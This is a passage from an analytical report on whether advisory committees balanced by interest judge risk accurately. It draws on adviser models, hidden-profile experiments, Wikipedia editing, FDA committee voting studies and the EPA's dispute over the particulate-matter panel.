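Two advisers who both want a higher limit don't check each other in this way. The first can exaggerate a little, expecting the second to go along. In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, rescaled to the solvent, one adviser wants the limit 2.5 ppm too high and the other about 11 ppm too high. If the official consults only the less biased adviser, they learn which of four ranges contains the threshold: 0 to 10, 10 to 30, 30 to 60 or 60 to 100. If the official relies on both, the best possible division puts everything above 34 ppm in one range, and the expected squared error nearly triples. The official does best by ignoring the more biased adviser, so a second industry representative adds nothing. This result assumes that the two advisers know exactly the same things. A second solvent maker with its own unpublished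 exposure data could still be worth hearing.

An adviser whose bias is at least half the range, here 50 ppm, reveals nothing when consulted alone. Two such extremists on opposite sides also reveal nothing together, which Krishna and Morgan call the crossfire effect. An extremist can still be useful when paired with a more moderate adviser, but only if the moderate speaks last.

Several of the model's assumptions favor this result. It has only two advisers, and both know the threshold, whereas real committees are larger and their members do not know it. The model also has other equilibria, including one in which the official ignores everybody, and nothing guarantees that people will reach the most informative one. However, limiting the debate to two speeches may understate how much opposing advisers can help. In the journal version, *A model of expertise* (2001), a longer debate with rebuttals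 can lead the advisers to reveal everything.

For committee design, the most important assumption is that the official knows which way each adviser leans. This assumption fits representative members better than independent experts, whose leanings may not be on record. Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar (2024), in *Communicating Bias*, have since modelled advisers who alone know their own biases and can make unverifiable statements about them before the decision maker chooses whom to consult.

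The advisers must also understand the technical question, so a union that sends a toxicologist fits the model better than one that sends a negotiator. The official must also hear the disagreement. If a committee settles its differences in private and reports one agreed figure, it removes the risk of public contradiction that kept both sides honest. Bargaining under a veto also creates incentives of its own.

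### Dissent and information that nobody shares

Committees can also fail when all their members want the right answer, because each may hold a few facts that the others lack and that never come up in discussion. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, problems in which each member's own information points to a wrong answer and only the combined information points to the right one. The solvent committee would face a hidden profile if the toxicologist's studies and the union member's knowledge of the fans each looked reassuring alone but together showed that workers were in danger.

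Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked students to act as an airline's selection committee and choose one of four pilots. Each pilot had ten attributes. The best candidate had seven good and three bad, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only six attributes per pilot, chosen so that the three weaker candidates looked better than the best one. The students studied their sheets, privately named a favourite and handed everything in. The researchers then used these preferences to form groups of three, which had to reach a unanimous decision from memory.

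| What members favoured before the discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong pilot | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one favoured the best pilot | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| All had seen the full file | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when everybody was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. In one group that agreed, members compared preferences, found that they matched and stopped without discussing any information. A single dissenter helped about as much as a three-way split, with success rates of 44% and 43%. This suggests that viewpoints don't need equal numbers of seats, at least for getting members to share information.

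This experiment uses the most rigorous of the three ways of judging accuracy described earlier, since the researchers knew the right answer. But the evidence that disagreement helps when everyone is wrong is fairly thin. The gap between 7% and 26% is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), and in the original hidden-profile study, from 1985, groups designed to disagree solved the problem 12% of the time and groups designed to agree 24%. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that the earlier study tried to create disagreement indirectly, by varying what people read, and that this worked poorly. In their own study, they could not assign people to groups wholly at random. Students who spotted the best pilot from a misleading sheet may have been better judges to begin with, which could account for part of the 62%.

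A student exercise is also very different from a safety committee. The students knew that one answer was correct, and all of them stood to win a music voucher if they found it. A solvent maker's representative may have good reasons to keep quiet about an awkward fact. Toma and Butera argue in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information* that members of real groups often have competitive incentives, while much of what psychologists know about information sharing comes from the classic hidden-profile experiments.

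A committee may not need stakeholders to get the benefits of dissent, either. Reviews that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite found that groups also decide better when someone has the job of arguing against the favoured option. An agency could assign that job to one of its own toxicologists. But the toxicologist would know only what the other specialists know, and so could not supply the union's information about the fans.

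### What politically mixed editors do for Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteer editors offer evidence on a much larger scale. They often disagree about politics but have to produce one shared text. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017) examined about 230,000 English-language articles on politics, social issues and science. The researchers placed each editor on a scale from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) according to how much text they had added to articles about American liberalism and American conservatism. They measured a team's polarisation by the variance of its editors' scores. They graded the articles with an algorithm that Wikipedia's parent organisation had trained on editors' own ratings, which used six grades from a bare stub to a featured article.

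Articles by polarised teams had higher grades in all three fields, after allowing for article length, the number of edits and editors, and editors' experience. Each extra unit of variance multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19 for politics and by about 2 for social issues and science. But a full unit is a very large difference, because a variance of 1 would mean that half the editors sat at each extreme, and the variance across all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the regression used the raw variance, as the paper describes, a rise of 0.04 corresponds to odds about 12% higher for political articles and less than 3% higher for the other two fields. The advantage of political balance looks small in science, the closest of the three fields to risk assessment.

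The editors' discussion pages may show how the benefit arises. Polarised teams debated for longer and with less abuse, kept to a narrower range of topics and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules, such as the one requiring a neutral point of view. Administrators can also lock pages and ban people. So these mixed teams worked under enforceable rules on evidence and conduct, which not every advisory committee has.

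Wikipedia editors also reported in a survey that lone editors who tried to correct the slant of an article maintained by a like-minded group got into bitter disputes, which often ended in bans. In the pilot experiment, by contrast, one dissenter was enough, probably because the student groups had to be unanimous, so nobody could outvote or remove the dissenter. A single consumer representative on a committee that decides by majority may be closer to the position of the lone Wikipedia editor.

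The grades are a weak measure of accuracy. The algorithm matches human raters' grades 63% of the time and comes within one grade 91% of the time, but it grades from features of the text, and nobody checked the facts in the articles. The political scale is also rough. Among the 28 American survey respondents whom the researchers could compare, it had a correlation of 0.35 with their stated party. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that editors chose their own articles, so people willing to work with opponents may be better editors. Randomly assigned polarised teams might do no better than uniform ones, and an appointed committee is more like an assigned team than a voluntary one.

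Other language editions of Wikipedia offer some support. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), a qualitative comparison of the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, counts political disagreement among editors as one of the Serbian edition's strengths. Because it compares only a few communities and relies on Shi and colleagues for its explanation, it illustrates their result more than it replicates it.

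### Beierle's 239 environmental decisions

Evidence from actual government decisions is harder to find. *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (Beierle 2000), which became a journal article in 2002, is the largest early collection. It responded to worries like those of EPA's Science Advisory Board, which had asked in a 1999 letter whether stakeholder processes were drawing the agency away from good science. Beierle and two colleagues screened more than 1,800 published case studies of public involvement in American environmental decisions and kept 239. They read each one and scored over 100 features on a standard form.

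Most of the cases concerned one place, such as a contaminated site or a park, and 56% involved an advisory committee. Beierle scored the quality of the outcome on eight criteria:

- whether the decision was more cost-effective than the likely alternative
- whether it left some participants better off and none worse off
- whether participants or the case study's author thought it an improvement
- whether it was better on some other measure, such as its technical quality
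- whether participants added information
- whether they contributed to the technical analysis
- whether they produced new ideas
- whether they took a broader view of the problem

Of the 172 cases with enough information to score, 117 (68%) rated high, 24 medium and 31 low. Beierle concluded there was little reason to fear that stakeholder processes were producing poor decisions.

Some individual cases are good evidence for the argument from local knowledge. On the Buffalo River in New York State, a citizens' committee did much to improve the data on water quality. At a former nuclear weapons plant in Fernald, Ohio, the Department of Energy credited a citizens' task force with designing a clean-up plan that would save taxpayers over $2 billion.

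But the criteria only partly measure whether a judgment was accurate. Leaving nobody worse off is a measure of agreement, and Beierle could score it in 70 cases, as many as technical analysis and more than any other criterion. The petrol negotiation that led to MTBE in groundwater would probably have scored well on it when the parties signed. The criteria on adding information and analysis are more relevant to accuracy, but the coders recorded only whether participants contributed something, not whether it was correct. In 72 of the 172 cases, the overall score was based on a single criterion.

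Some participants in a plan to protect wildlife habitat in Clark County, Nevada, said that "at times the biological ideal was compromised" but that the result was the best possible. Beierle gave the case a medium score for technical and other quality. That score may be fair for a management plan, which has to weigh wildlife against development. A panel estimating how much habitat a species needs would deserve a lower score for the same compromise.

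Beierle checked for biased case selection. Some authors had picked a case because it was a success or a failure, or had been closely involved in it. These potentially biased cases rated high 73% of the time, against 68% for the rest, a difference well within chance. The check could only compare cases that somebody wrote up. Beierle argued that researchers have reasons to publish failures too, especially in dissertations that compare several cases, but a committee that fell apart after two meetings may still leave little to study. Also, only 58 of the 239 case studies mentioned whether participants added information. Participants did so in 49 cases, which is 84% of those 58 but only 21% of the total.

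The study also had no control group. Beierle compared each decision with whatever alternative the participants or the author had in mind, and none of the 239 cases shows what a panel of independent experts would have decided. Beierle replies that the realistic alternative to stakeholder involvement is ordinary agency decision-making, which political pressure and interest groups already sway. That is a good reason for an agency to consult stakeholders when it would otherwise decide alone, but it is less helpful to a ministry choosing between nine toxicologists and a mixed committee.

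Surprisingly, processes that sought consensus were rated high more often. Formal negotiations and mediations, where the parties had to agree, rated high in 81% of cases, compared with 69% for advisory committees that sought consensus, 63% for committees that did not, and 53% for public meetings. Beierle suggests that people who have to persuade their opponents look harder for evidence and expose weak claims, much as the dissenting student groups did. But Beierle notes that the consensus processes often lasted longer, had more money and attracted more committed participants. The scoring also favours them, since a process that ends only when everybody signs will naturally do well on a criterion about leaving nobody worse off.

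Beierle separately measured the scientific resources behind each process, based on participants' training and access to expertise. Most participants had significant technical capacity in about 40% of the cases with data, and some did in another 45%. Because few of these groups were made up of laypeople, their results cannot show what happens when balance displaces expertise. Training and access to expertise also correlated only weakly (0.22) with the quality of outcomes. Beierle's explanation is that some well-informed groups had little power over the decision, and that the outcome measure covers much more than technical quality.

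### The 2008 review

Federal agencies, including the Department of Energy and the FDA, later requested a broader assessment, which the National Research Council published as *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008). The review compared more and less participatory processes on quality, legitimacy and the capacity of those involved, and examined whether gains on one came at the expense of another. It concluded that participation, when done well, improves the quality of agencies' environmental decisions and makes the people affected more likely to see those decisions as legitimate. The Council also considered critics' argument that participation slows decisions and can lower their quality by bringing in people unfamiliar with the science.

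The conclusion depends heavily on the words "when done well". If a process counts as well done because it produced a good decision, the conclusion is true by definition. The Council partly avoided this problem by setting out principles for running participation, which allow an agency to judge the process before it knows the result. It also reported that participation done poorly "has done more harm than good", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Research Council* (2008). An agency that can't follow the principles, perhaps for lack of time or money, therefore can't assume that poor participation is better than none.

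Newer work reaches a similar conclusion. In *Participation improves environmental governance*, whose title continues "but not always", Jager, Challies and colleagues used Beierle's general method of coding many published cases, because single cases and small comparisons still dominate the field.

The 2008 review's main limitation for a committee on the solvent is its breadth. The Council counted any organised process that engages the public in assessing, planning, managing or monitoring the environment, so its conclusion covers public hearings on forests as well as panels with assigned seats. Someone can accept that hearing from workers and manufacturers improves a decision and still doubt that either should vote on the exposure level at which nerve damage begins.

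## What members' votes show in US drug committees

Researchers can study balanced representation more closely in FDA drug committees than in Beierle's cases. Committee members vote by name on yes-or-no questions and declare their financial ties beforehand, and the drugs they recommend later accumulate a public safety record. Most members are scientists, but a few represent stakeholders, so researchers can compare how the two groups vote.

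### How a drug committee works

The FDA has more than 30 advisory committees, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). A committee averages about ten standing members, who serve staggered four-year terms, according to Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues' *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (2009). The agency adds temporary members for a single meeting when a committee lacks a quorum or a needed speciality. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* covers 88 meetings, at which half of the members were temporary and the median committee had 15 people.

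Most seats go to physicians, statisticians and other scientists. By law a drug committee also has a consumer representative, who gives the general public's perspective. Since 1991 the FDA has also appointed a patient representative, who speaks for people affected by the disease under discussion (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026, *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*). Both usually vote. An industry representative joins the discussion but has no vote. Although the consumer and patient members are called representatives, the FDA treats them as temporary government employees, like the scientists, so the conflict-of-interest statute covers them. The industry representative is the only member it does not cover.

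A meeting usually takes one day. Beforehand, the FDA and the drug's sponsor (the company seeking approval) each send the members a briefing paper, and the FDA writes the questions for the vote. At the meeting, both present their evidence, the members question them, and anyone may speak in a public hearing. The members then discuss the questions and vote. Since August 2007 they have voted simultaneously, usually by pressing a button, and explained their votes afterwards. The FDA considers both the discussion and the tally, but is not bound by the vote.

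### Members with financial ties

Scientists on these committees serve as independent experts, but many have consulted for drug companies or own shares in them. If such interests shape judgments about safety, these members' votes should differ from those of members without them.

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, read the transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one voter disclosed a financial tie at 73% of the meetings, but the FDA rarely excluded anyone. At the 76 meetings with a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug, removing every voter with a tie would not have changed any outcome.

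The researchers then compared members at the same meeting using relative risk, which is the chance that a member with a tie votes for the drug divided by the chance that a member without one does. Members with ties to a competitor of the sponsor were about 20% more likely to vote for the drug (relative risk 1.20, 95% confidence interval 1.12 to 1.28). For members with ties to the sponsor, the relative risk was 0.74, but that estimate came from only 11 meetings, and its confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 1.39.

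Lurie worked for Public Citizen, which had sued over the food-safety committee. The FDA accepted the analysis but disputed its interpretation. It argued that a consultant to a rival company gains if the drug fails, so a vote for the drug goes against that member's interest.

The agency then paid for a study by Ackerley and colleagues at the consultancy Eastern Research Group. They added vaccine and device committees and extended the data to March 2008, for a total of 172 votes. The relative risk was 0.85 for sponsor ties and 1.13 for competitor ties, and neither differed significantly from 1. They also simulated members with competitor ties voting like their colleagues without ties, which predicted about 82 votes for the product, with a plausible range of 72 to 93. These members actually cast 95. Removing all voters with ties would have changed 7 of 139 outcomes, mostly by creating or breaking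 an even split. Only one result would have flipped from yes to no, a 9–6 vote in 2007 on giving the flu vaccine FluMist to young children.

These results probably understate the influence of large stakes, because the FDA had already excluded some members with the biggest ones. The analysis also counted a small shareholding the same as a large consulting contract. Lurie and colleagues left out a 2005 meeting on three painkillers because it fell outside their study period and the FDA classed it as a general discussion. At that meeting, 93% of the votes cast by people who had consulted for the makers favoured the drugs, against 56% of the votes by members without conflicts. Without the consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

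*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used a much larger dataset of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It separated members whose only ties were to the sponsor from members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors, and reported the results as odds ratios.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A member who votes for a drug 60% of the time has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 1.49 raises those odds to about 2.2, or a 69% chance, so the member is not 49% more likely to vote yes. The table applies each of Pham-Kanter's odds ratios to the same 60% starting point, which is only an illustration.

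| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 (not significant) | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Service on advisory boards for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 88% |

The estimate for advisory boards is statistically significant but imprecise. Its p-value of 0.005 implies a confidence interval from about 1.6 to 15.

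### Do opposed interests cancel out?

Pham-Kanter's results give only weak support to the case for balance by interest. Members with money from both sides voted much like members with money from neither, with an odds ratio of 1.16 for favoring the sponsor, compared with 1.49 for members with ties only to the sponsor. But the gap between 1.49 and 1.16 could easily be chance. The p-values imply that the true odds ratio for members with ties to both sides lies between about 0.8 and 1.8, a range that includes 1.49. A direct comparison, treating the two estimates as independent, gives a p-value of roughly 0.4.

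For members' financial ties to cancel out, money from competitors would also have to push members against the drug. Ackerley and colleagues found that, if anything, members with ties to competitors were more likely to vote for it. Some of these members also had ties to the sponsor, which makes the result harder to interpret. But members disclosed more than three times as many ties to competitors as to sponsors, so most of the group probably had no sponsor tie.

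Lurie and colleagues also suggested that a tie to any drug company may signal a favourable attitude to the industry. For example, a cardiologist who advises three makers of blood-pressure drugs may already think well of those drugs. Ties may also reflect expertise, since companies hire people who know the field. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec found a weak positive link between ties and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and a significant negative link under a broader one. Members' expertise and other characteristics explained their votes better than either measure of conflict. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) also treats ties as a possible sign of expertise, and uses a statistical model to separate each member's skill from bias.

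On this view, a specialist whom several companies hire depends less on any one of them, which would explain the 1.16 without any cancelling. The high figure for sponsors' advisory boards may also have another explanation, because companies choose their own advisers and may invite doctors who believed in the drug before they were paid.

The pattern therefore gives little support to balancing a sponsor's consultant with a competitor's. The competitor's consultant may not offset the sponsor's influence on the committee, and the models of opposed advisers apply only when the advisers lean in opposite directions.

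Excluding everyone with ties can also leave a committee without expertise it needs. A 2005 meeting on the heart risks of the diabetes drug muraglitazar had no cardiologist, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest. But 7 of the 16 committees that Lurie and colleagues studied kept their rate of ties at or below 20%, so the FDA can often find qualified people without ties.

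### Consumer and patient representatives

The votes of consumer and patient representatives are a more direct test of balance by interest. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) analysed 10,466 votes on 813 questions between 1996 and 2014. In its model, each member privately estimates the probability that the correct answer is yes, and votes yes if that probability exceeds a personal threshold. The average threshold was 0.58, compared with 0.67 for consumer representatives and 0.49 for patient representatives.

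If the evidence left everyone 60% confident that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, the patient representative and the average member would vote for it, and the consumer representative would vote against it. In decision theory, the consumer representative's threshold of 0.67 fits someone who considers a wrong yes about twice as bad as a wrong no, while the patient representative's threshold of 0.49 fits someone who considers them about equally bad. The two representatives disagree about how much risk to accept, which is a question for risk management. Their thresholds differ from the average by the same amount in opposite directions, so adding one of each to a committee would leave its average threshold roughly unchanged.

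Newham and Midjord also estimated that both kinds of representative had less precise information than the regular members. Their seats therefore seem to add a range of values but reduce accuracy somewhat, much like the less expert panel in the earlier averaging example. That conclusion depends on a model that infers members' thresholds and precision from their votes alone, so it would miss a representative who changed other members' minds by describing what the disease is like.

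The representatives may not be independent of the industry either. Kanter and Mankowitz examined 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, the patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy organisation that received money from drug companies, and at 11% the organisation had received money from the sponsor. Consumer representatives had industry-funded affiliations at 89% of the meetings of the nervous system committee. Many of these affiliations were not disclosed at the meetings. Kanter and Mankowitz did not examine votes. The high threshold that Newham and Midjord found suggests that consumer representatives were cautious despite these ties, though Newham and Midjord's data mostly come from earlier years.

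### Who speaks at the public hearing

Anyone can speak at the public hearing, but the speakers are far from representative of the public. Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory* describes a study of 1,481 testimonies at 161 meetings from 2015 to 2023. Patients and their families gave 48% of the testimonies, clinicians 21%, and public health advocates without ties to a disease group 13%. Overall, 82% of speakers supported approval, rising to 99% among patients and relatives with personal experience of the drug, often from a clinical trial. Public health advocates were the exception, and 72% of their testimonies did not support approval.

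Of the speakers, 43% declared a conflict of interest, usually that they or their organisation had received money from a drug maker. The true share may be higher, because speakers don't have to declare conflicts. Those with a declared conflict were 11% more likely to support the drug. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* reports odds ratios of 3.0 to 6.1 across several earlier studies for favourable testimony by speakers with financial conflicts, but the evidence on committee members is mixed.

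The slant has causes besides money. People who did well on a drug have a reason to travel to a hearing, while those it killed cannot come and those who dropped out of the trial may have lost interest. Sponsors also pay for some of the travel, and Lurie and colleagues recorded 47 instances. Nobody has shown that the testimony changes votes, and the study of 161 meetings was not designed to test this. But the hearing shows that letting everyone speak can produce a less balanced set of views than choosing speakers would.

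### Voting in turn and voting at once

Until August 2007, members of an FDA committee announced and explained their votes one after another. The agency changed the rule because it feared that later voters would copy earlier ones, which economists call herding. Using this change, Newham and Midjord estimated that about half of the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. They estimated that members actually switched about 9% of the votes cast in turn, or about one vote per question on a panel of 13. Temporary members were more likely to herd than regular ones, and patient representatives were the least likely.

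*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory* covers split votes on a heart-device panel from 1997 to 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more often in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or all at once. If members simply copied earlier speakers, later speakers would be in the minority less often. But the analysis left out unanimous votes, which are what would result if every member followed the earlier speakers.

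The 2007 change in voting method also affected what members talked about. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* analyses 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016. After the change, the share of questions that ended in a unanimous vote fell from about 45% to 26%, and discussions ranged more widely. The researchers measured this range with software that represents each word as a point in space, with similar words close together, and calculated how far the words in each transcript spread out. Once they allowed for the wider discussions, the direct effect of the voting method on unanimity fell by more than half and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

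The researchers' explanation is that members have less reason to question colleagues if they can hear their votes before casting their own. After the change, members directed more of their questions to one another (9.9%, up from 8.0%) and shared the speaking time more equally. The hidden-profile experiments show how much a group's decisions suffer when members keep information to themselves. The new voting rule seems to have led members to share more of what they knew, without adding any seats.

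### Why a favourable vote is not an error

The studies of financial ties all measure how members voted, not whether they were right. If a drug turns out to be safe and useful, a consultant who voted for it was right. Pham-Kanter's odds ratios are evidence of a difference between members, which could come from bias, knowledge or prior opinion.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* includes a rare attempt to count mistakes. The researchers followed 215 drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved. They counted an error if a drug later left the market for safety or effectiveness reasons or received a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent warning about severe side effects.

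| Later event | Members voted in turn | Members voted at once |
|---|---|---|
| Drug left the market | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| New boxed warning on a drug approved without one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Stronger boxed warning on a drug approved with one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

Committees recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so they did not become stricter. This suggests that they judged the risks better. But drugs approved later had less time to reveal problems, and after the researchers adjusted for this, only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically significant. Every committee switched at once, so there was no comparison group. Congress also tightened the rules on financial conflicts from October 2007. The main results on discussion and unanimity held within three years of the change and among meetings with the same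 chair, but these checks can't fully separate the effects of two reforms that began two months apart.

The count also has the usual weaknesses of a test against later evidence. A boxed warning may concern a harm too rare for any clinical trial to detect. The count leaves out wrongly rejected drugs, so it would favor consumer representatives, who have the highest threshold for approval.

Economists have tried to use a model to estimate accuracy in both directions. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (2024) uses transcripts of FDA meetings, which according to Canen (2024) cover every meeting held between 2007 and 2020. Deliberation made recommendations significantly more accurate, but changing committee membership did not uniformly improve them. This suggests that a different roster alone may not help much, though the model has to infer which recommendations were correct.

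### How the FDA uses its committees

FDA decisions agreed with committee votes 88% of the time overall, but the agency departed from negative votes far more often than from positive ones. Daval and colleagues found that, by late 2022, it had approved 97% of the new drugs that committees had supported since 2010 and a third of those they had voted down (20 of 60). Approval took a median of 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one, so some of the drugs voted down may have gained approval on new evidence, but the FDA rarely asked the committee to review them again. In one well-known case, the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab despite a near-unanimous vote against it.

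The FDA also decides whether to consult a committee. It held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. An earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite found that the share of new drugs that committees reviewed before approval fell from more than half in 2010 to 6% in 2021.

In 2025 the FDA began to hold expert panels whose members it chose itself. MedPage Today's *FDA ‘Expert Panels’ Raise Concerns of Evading Regulations, Ethics* lists antidepressants in pregnancy, hormone therapy for menopause, infant formula and talc as early topics. The commissioner, Marty Makary, and the principal deputy commissioner, Sara Brenner, usually moderated. Adriane Fugh-Berman, who directs Georgetown University's PharmedOut project and attended the menopause panel, suspected that the panels "may be a run around advisory committees". The agency usually vets the members of those committees and draws them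 from several occupations.

Formal committees have had trouble with appointments too. In July 2026 one considered easing restrictions on several peptides, unapproved drugs that are popular with followers of Kennedy, the health secretary. The panel was to include experts who promote the products (ABC News, 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*). The week before the meeting, FDA staff raised internal concerns about conflicts of interest (RAPS, *This Week at FDA*). The committee narrowly recommended broader use of four peptides, despite a lack of substantive evidence of their benefits and safety (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). Removing members with ties rarely changed an outcome in the older studies, but this vote was close enough that a few appointments could have decided it.

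GAO asked the FDA in March 2026 to set a timeline for completing its guidance on members' financial conflicts (Al-Faruque, 2026, *GAO calls on FDA to finalize guidance on adcomm COI*). According to Kanter and Mankowitz, the agency can also let someone take part despite a relationship that might make them appear biased, such as an active role in a patient group that receives money from the sponsor. It has done so at 27% of meetings and has never published these waivers.

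On 30 September 2026 the FDA (2026) called its committees a cornerstone of its regulatory process and announced a nationwide search for scientists and consumer representatives to fill vacancies. Two months later Brenner, who had helped moderate the hand-picked panels, returned as acting commissioner, according to *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026).

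## How organised interests gain control of a balanced committee

Whoever picks a committee's members has a lot of power over it, as the FDA's hand-picked panels suggest. But an organised interest can also pack an open vote with its supporters, outwork the other members or control which facts they see. Rules on balance mostly govern appointments, so they may not prevent these other kinds of capture, even on a committee whose membership looks fair.

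### The clean-air committee

The best-documented dispute over appointments concerns the EPA's Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC), which advises on national limits for common air pollutants. The most contested limit covers fine particles, or soot, from sources such as power plants and vehicle exhausts. Researchers have linked these particles to heart disease, lung disease and early death.

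The Clean Air Act gives the committee seven seats, including one for a member of the National Academy of Sciences, one for a physician and one for someone representing state air pollution agencies. According to EPA's *Review of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2020), the health-based limit must protect the public with an adequate margin of safety, and the Supreme Court has barred the agency from considering cost in setting it. The committee's job is therefore closer to risk assessment than proposing a legal limit for the solvent would be, though it isn't pure risk assessment, because the size of the margin is a policy choice that the law leaves to EPA's administrator.

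Seats on the committee are valuable because judges pay close attention to its advice. A lawyer writing for Mondaq called consistency with that advice "both a necessary and sufficient condition to surviving judicial review".

On 31 October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then EPA's administrator, barred scientists who held EPA research grants from the agency's advisory committees. Pruitt argued that the money compromised their independence, and said that members of three committees had received about $77 million in grants over three years. The directive also called for more new members, more members from state, tribal and local governments, and wider regional representation, so Pruitt could present it as an improvement in balance. It did not bar people who worked for regulated companies, and it exempted state, tribal and local agencies that held EPA grants. The ban mainly affected university researchers,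 many of whom rely on EPA to fund their work on pollution.

Several groups sued. In February 2020 a federal judge in New York found that EPA had not properly explained why it now thought grants biased advisers, and she later struck down the ban. In April the federal appeals court in Washington also ruled against the directive, partly because EPA had not considered how the change would affect the quality of scientific advice. EPA then dropped the ban. Both rulings rested on EPA's poor explanation, so they do not rule out a similar ban with better reasons. They also came too late to affect the committee's advice on fine particles, delivered in December 2019.

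### The panel that met anyway

Seven people can't cover epidemiology, toxicology, atmospheric chemistry, exposure measurement and statistics in much depth, so the committee had long worked with panels of additional specialists. On 11 October 2018 EPA disbanded the 20-member panel on fine particles, which had been working since 2015. The committee's seven members then had to review the evidence alone and on a faster timetable, according to the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Presents Testimony on the Draft EPA Policy Assessment for Particulate Matter*.

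That December, former members of the CASAC PM Review Panel (2018) urged the committee to recommend that EPA rescind Pruitt's directive and a May 2018 memorandum that changed the review process. Frey (2019), who had served on the panel, argued that the committee's seven members lacked the breadth, depth and diversity of expertise needed to advise EPA. The American Thoracic Society, which represents lung specialists, made a similar complaint. The committee itself asked EPA to bring back the panel or appoint one like it. Instead, EPA named a pool of consultants who answered the committee's questions in writing.

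EPA had a reasonable argument for moving faster. The Act requires a review every five years, but the agency had completed its previous reviews of particle limits in 1987, 1997, 2006 and 2012. The Act also requires only the seven-member committee and does not mention a panel.

The dismissed panel met anyway on 10 and 11 October 2019, hosted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The 20 members reviewed the draft policy assessment that EPA had sent the official committee, which allows a rare comparison of two groups of advisers working from the same document. Frey, Adams, Adgate and colleagues concluded in *Advice from the Independent Particulate Matter Review Panel* that the annual limit of 12 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³) did not protect public health, and recommended one between 8 and 10.

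The official committee could not agree on whether to keep the annual limit of 12 or change it. EPA kept the limit in December 2020.

In 2021 the Biden administration's EPA dismissed the committee and appointed a new one, again with a supporting panel. According to Jones (2026), in *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*, the new members unanimously found the limit of 12 inadequate, and a majority chose the same range as the dismissed panel. EPA set the limit at 9 in 2024.

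| Advisers | What they reviewed | Advice on the annual limit of 12 µg/m³ |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed panel, 20 members, October 2019 | EPA's September 2019 draft | Lower it to 8–10 |
| Official committee, 7 members, December 2019 | The same draft | No consensus: some would keep 12, others would revise it |
| Re-formed committee, 7 members, 2022 | A newer draft that included later studies | All found 12 inadequate; a majority favoured 8–10 and a minority 10–11 |

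### What the comparison shows

The gap between the first two rows is good evidence that the choice of members affected the advice, because the two groups reviewed the same draft within about two months of each other and neither could properly consider cost. The official committee also agreed to keep the separate daily limit of 35 µg/m³, while the dismissed panel wanted it cut to between 25 and 30.

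But the comparison doesn't show which change made the difference, because EPA had changed both who sat on the committee and how many specialists supported it. The seven members may have been less willing to tighten the limit, or less familiar with the newest epidemiology. If EPA had kept the panel and changed only the seven, the committee might have given different advice.

The dismissed panel was not a neutral comparison either. Its members had just lost their positions, and their host was campaigning against the administration that had removed them. Some had also worked on the research under review, including Douglas Dockery, who had led a 1993 study linking fine particles to early death. The 20 specialists also knew the same literature, so they may have shared its mistakes.

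The third row is not an independent confirmation of the first, because two of the seven members of the re-formed committee, Lianne Sheppard and Judith Chow, had sat on the dismissed panel. The newer draft also included studies that nobody had considered in 2019, so the change in the official advice could partly reflect new evidence.

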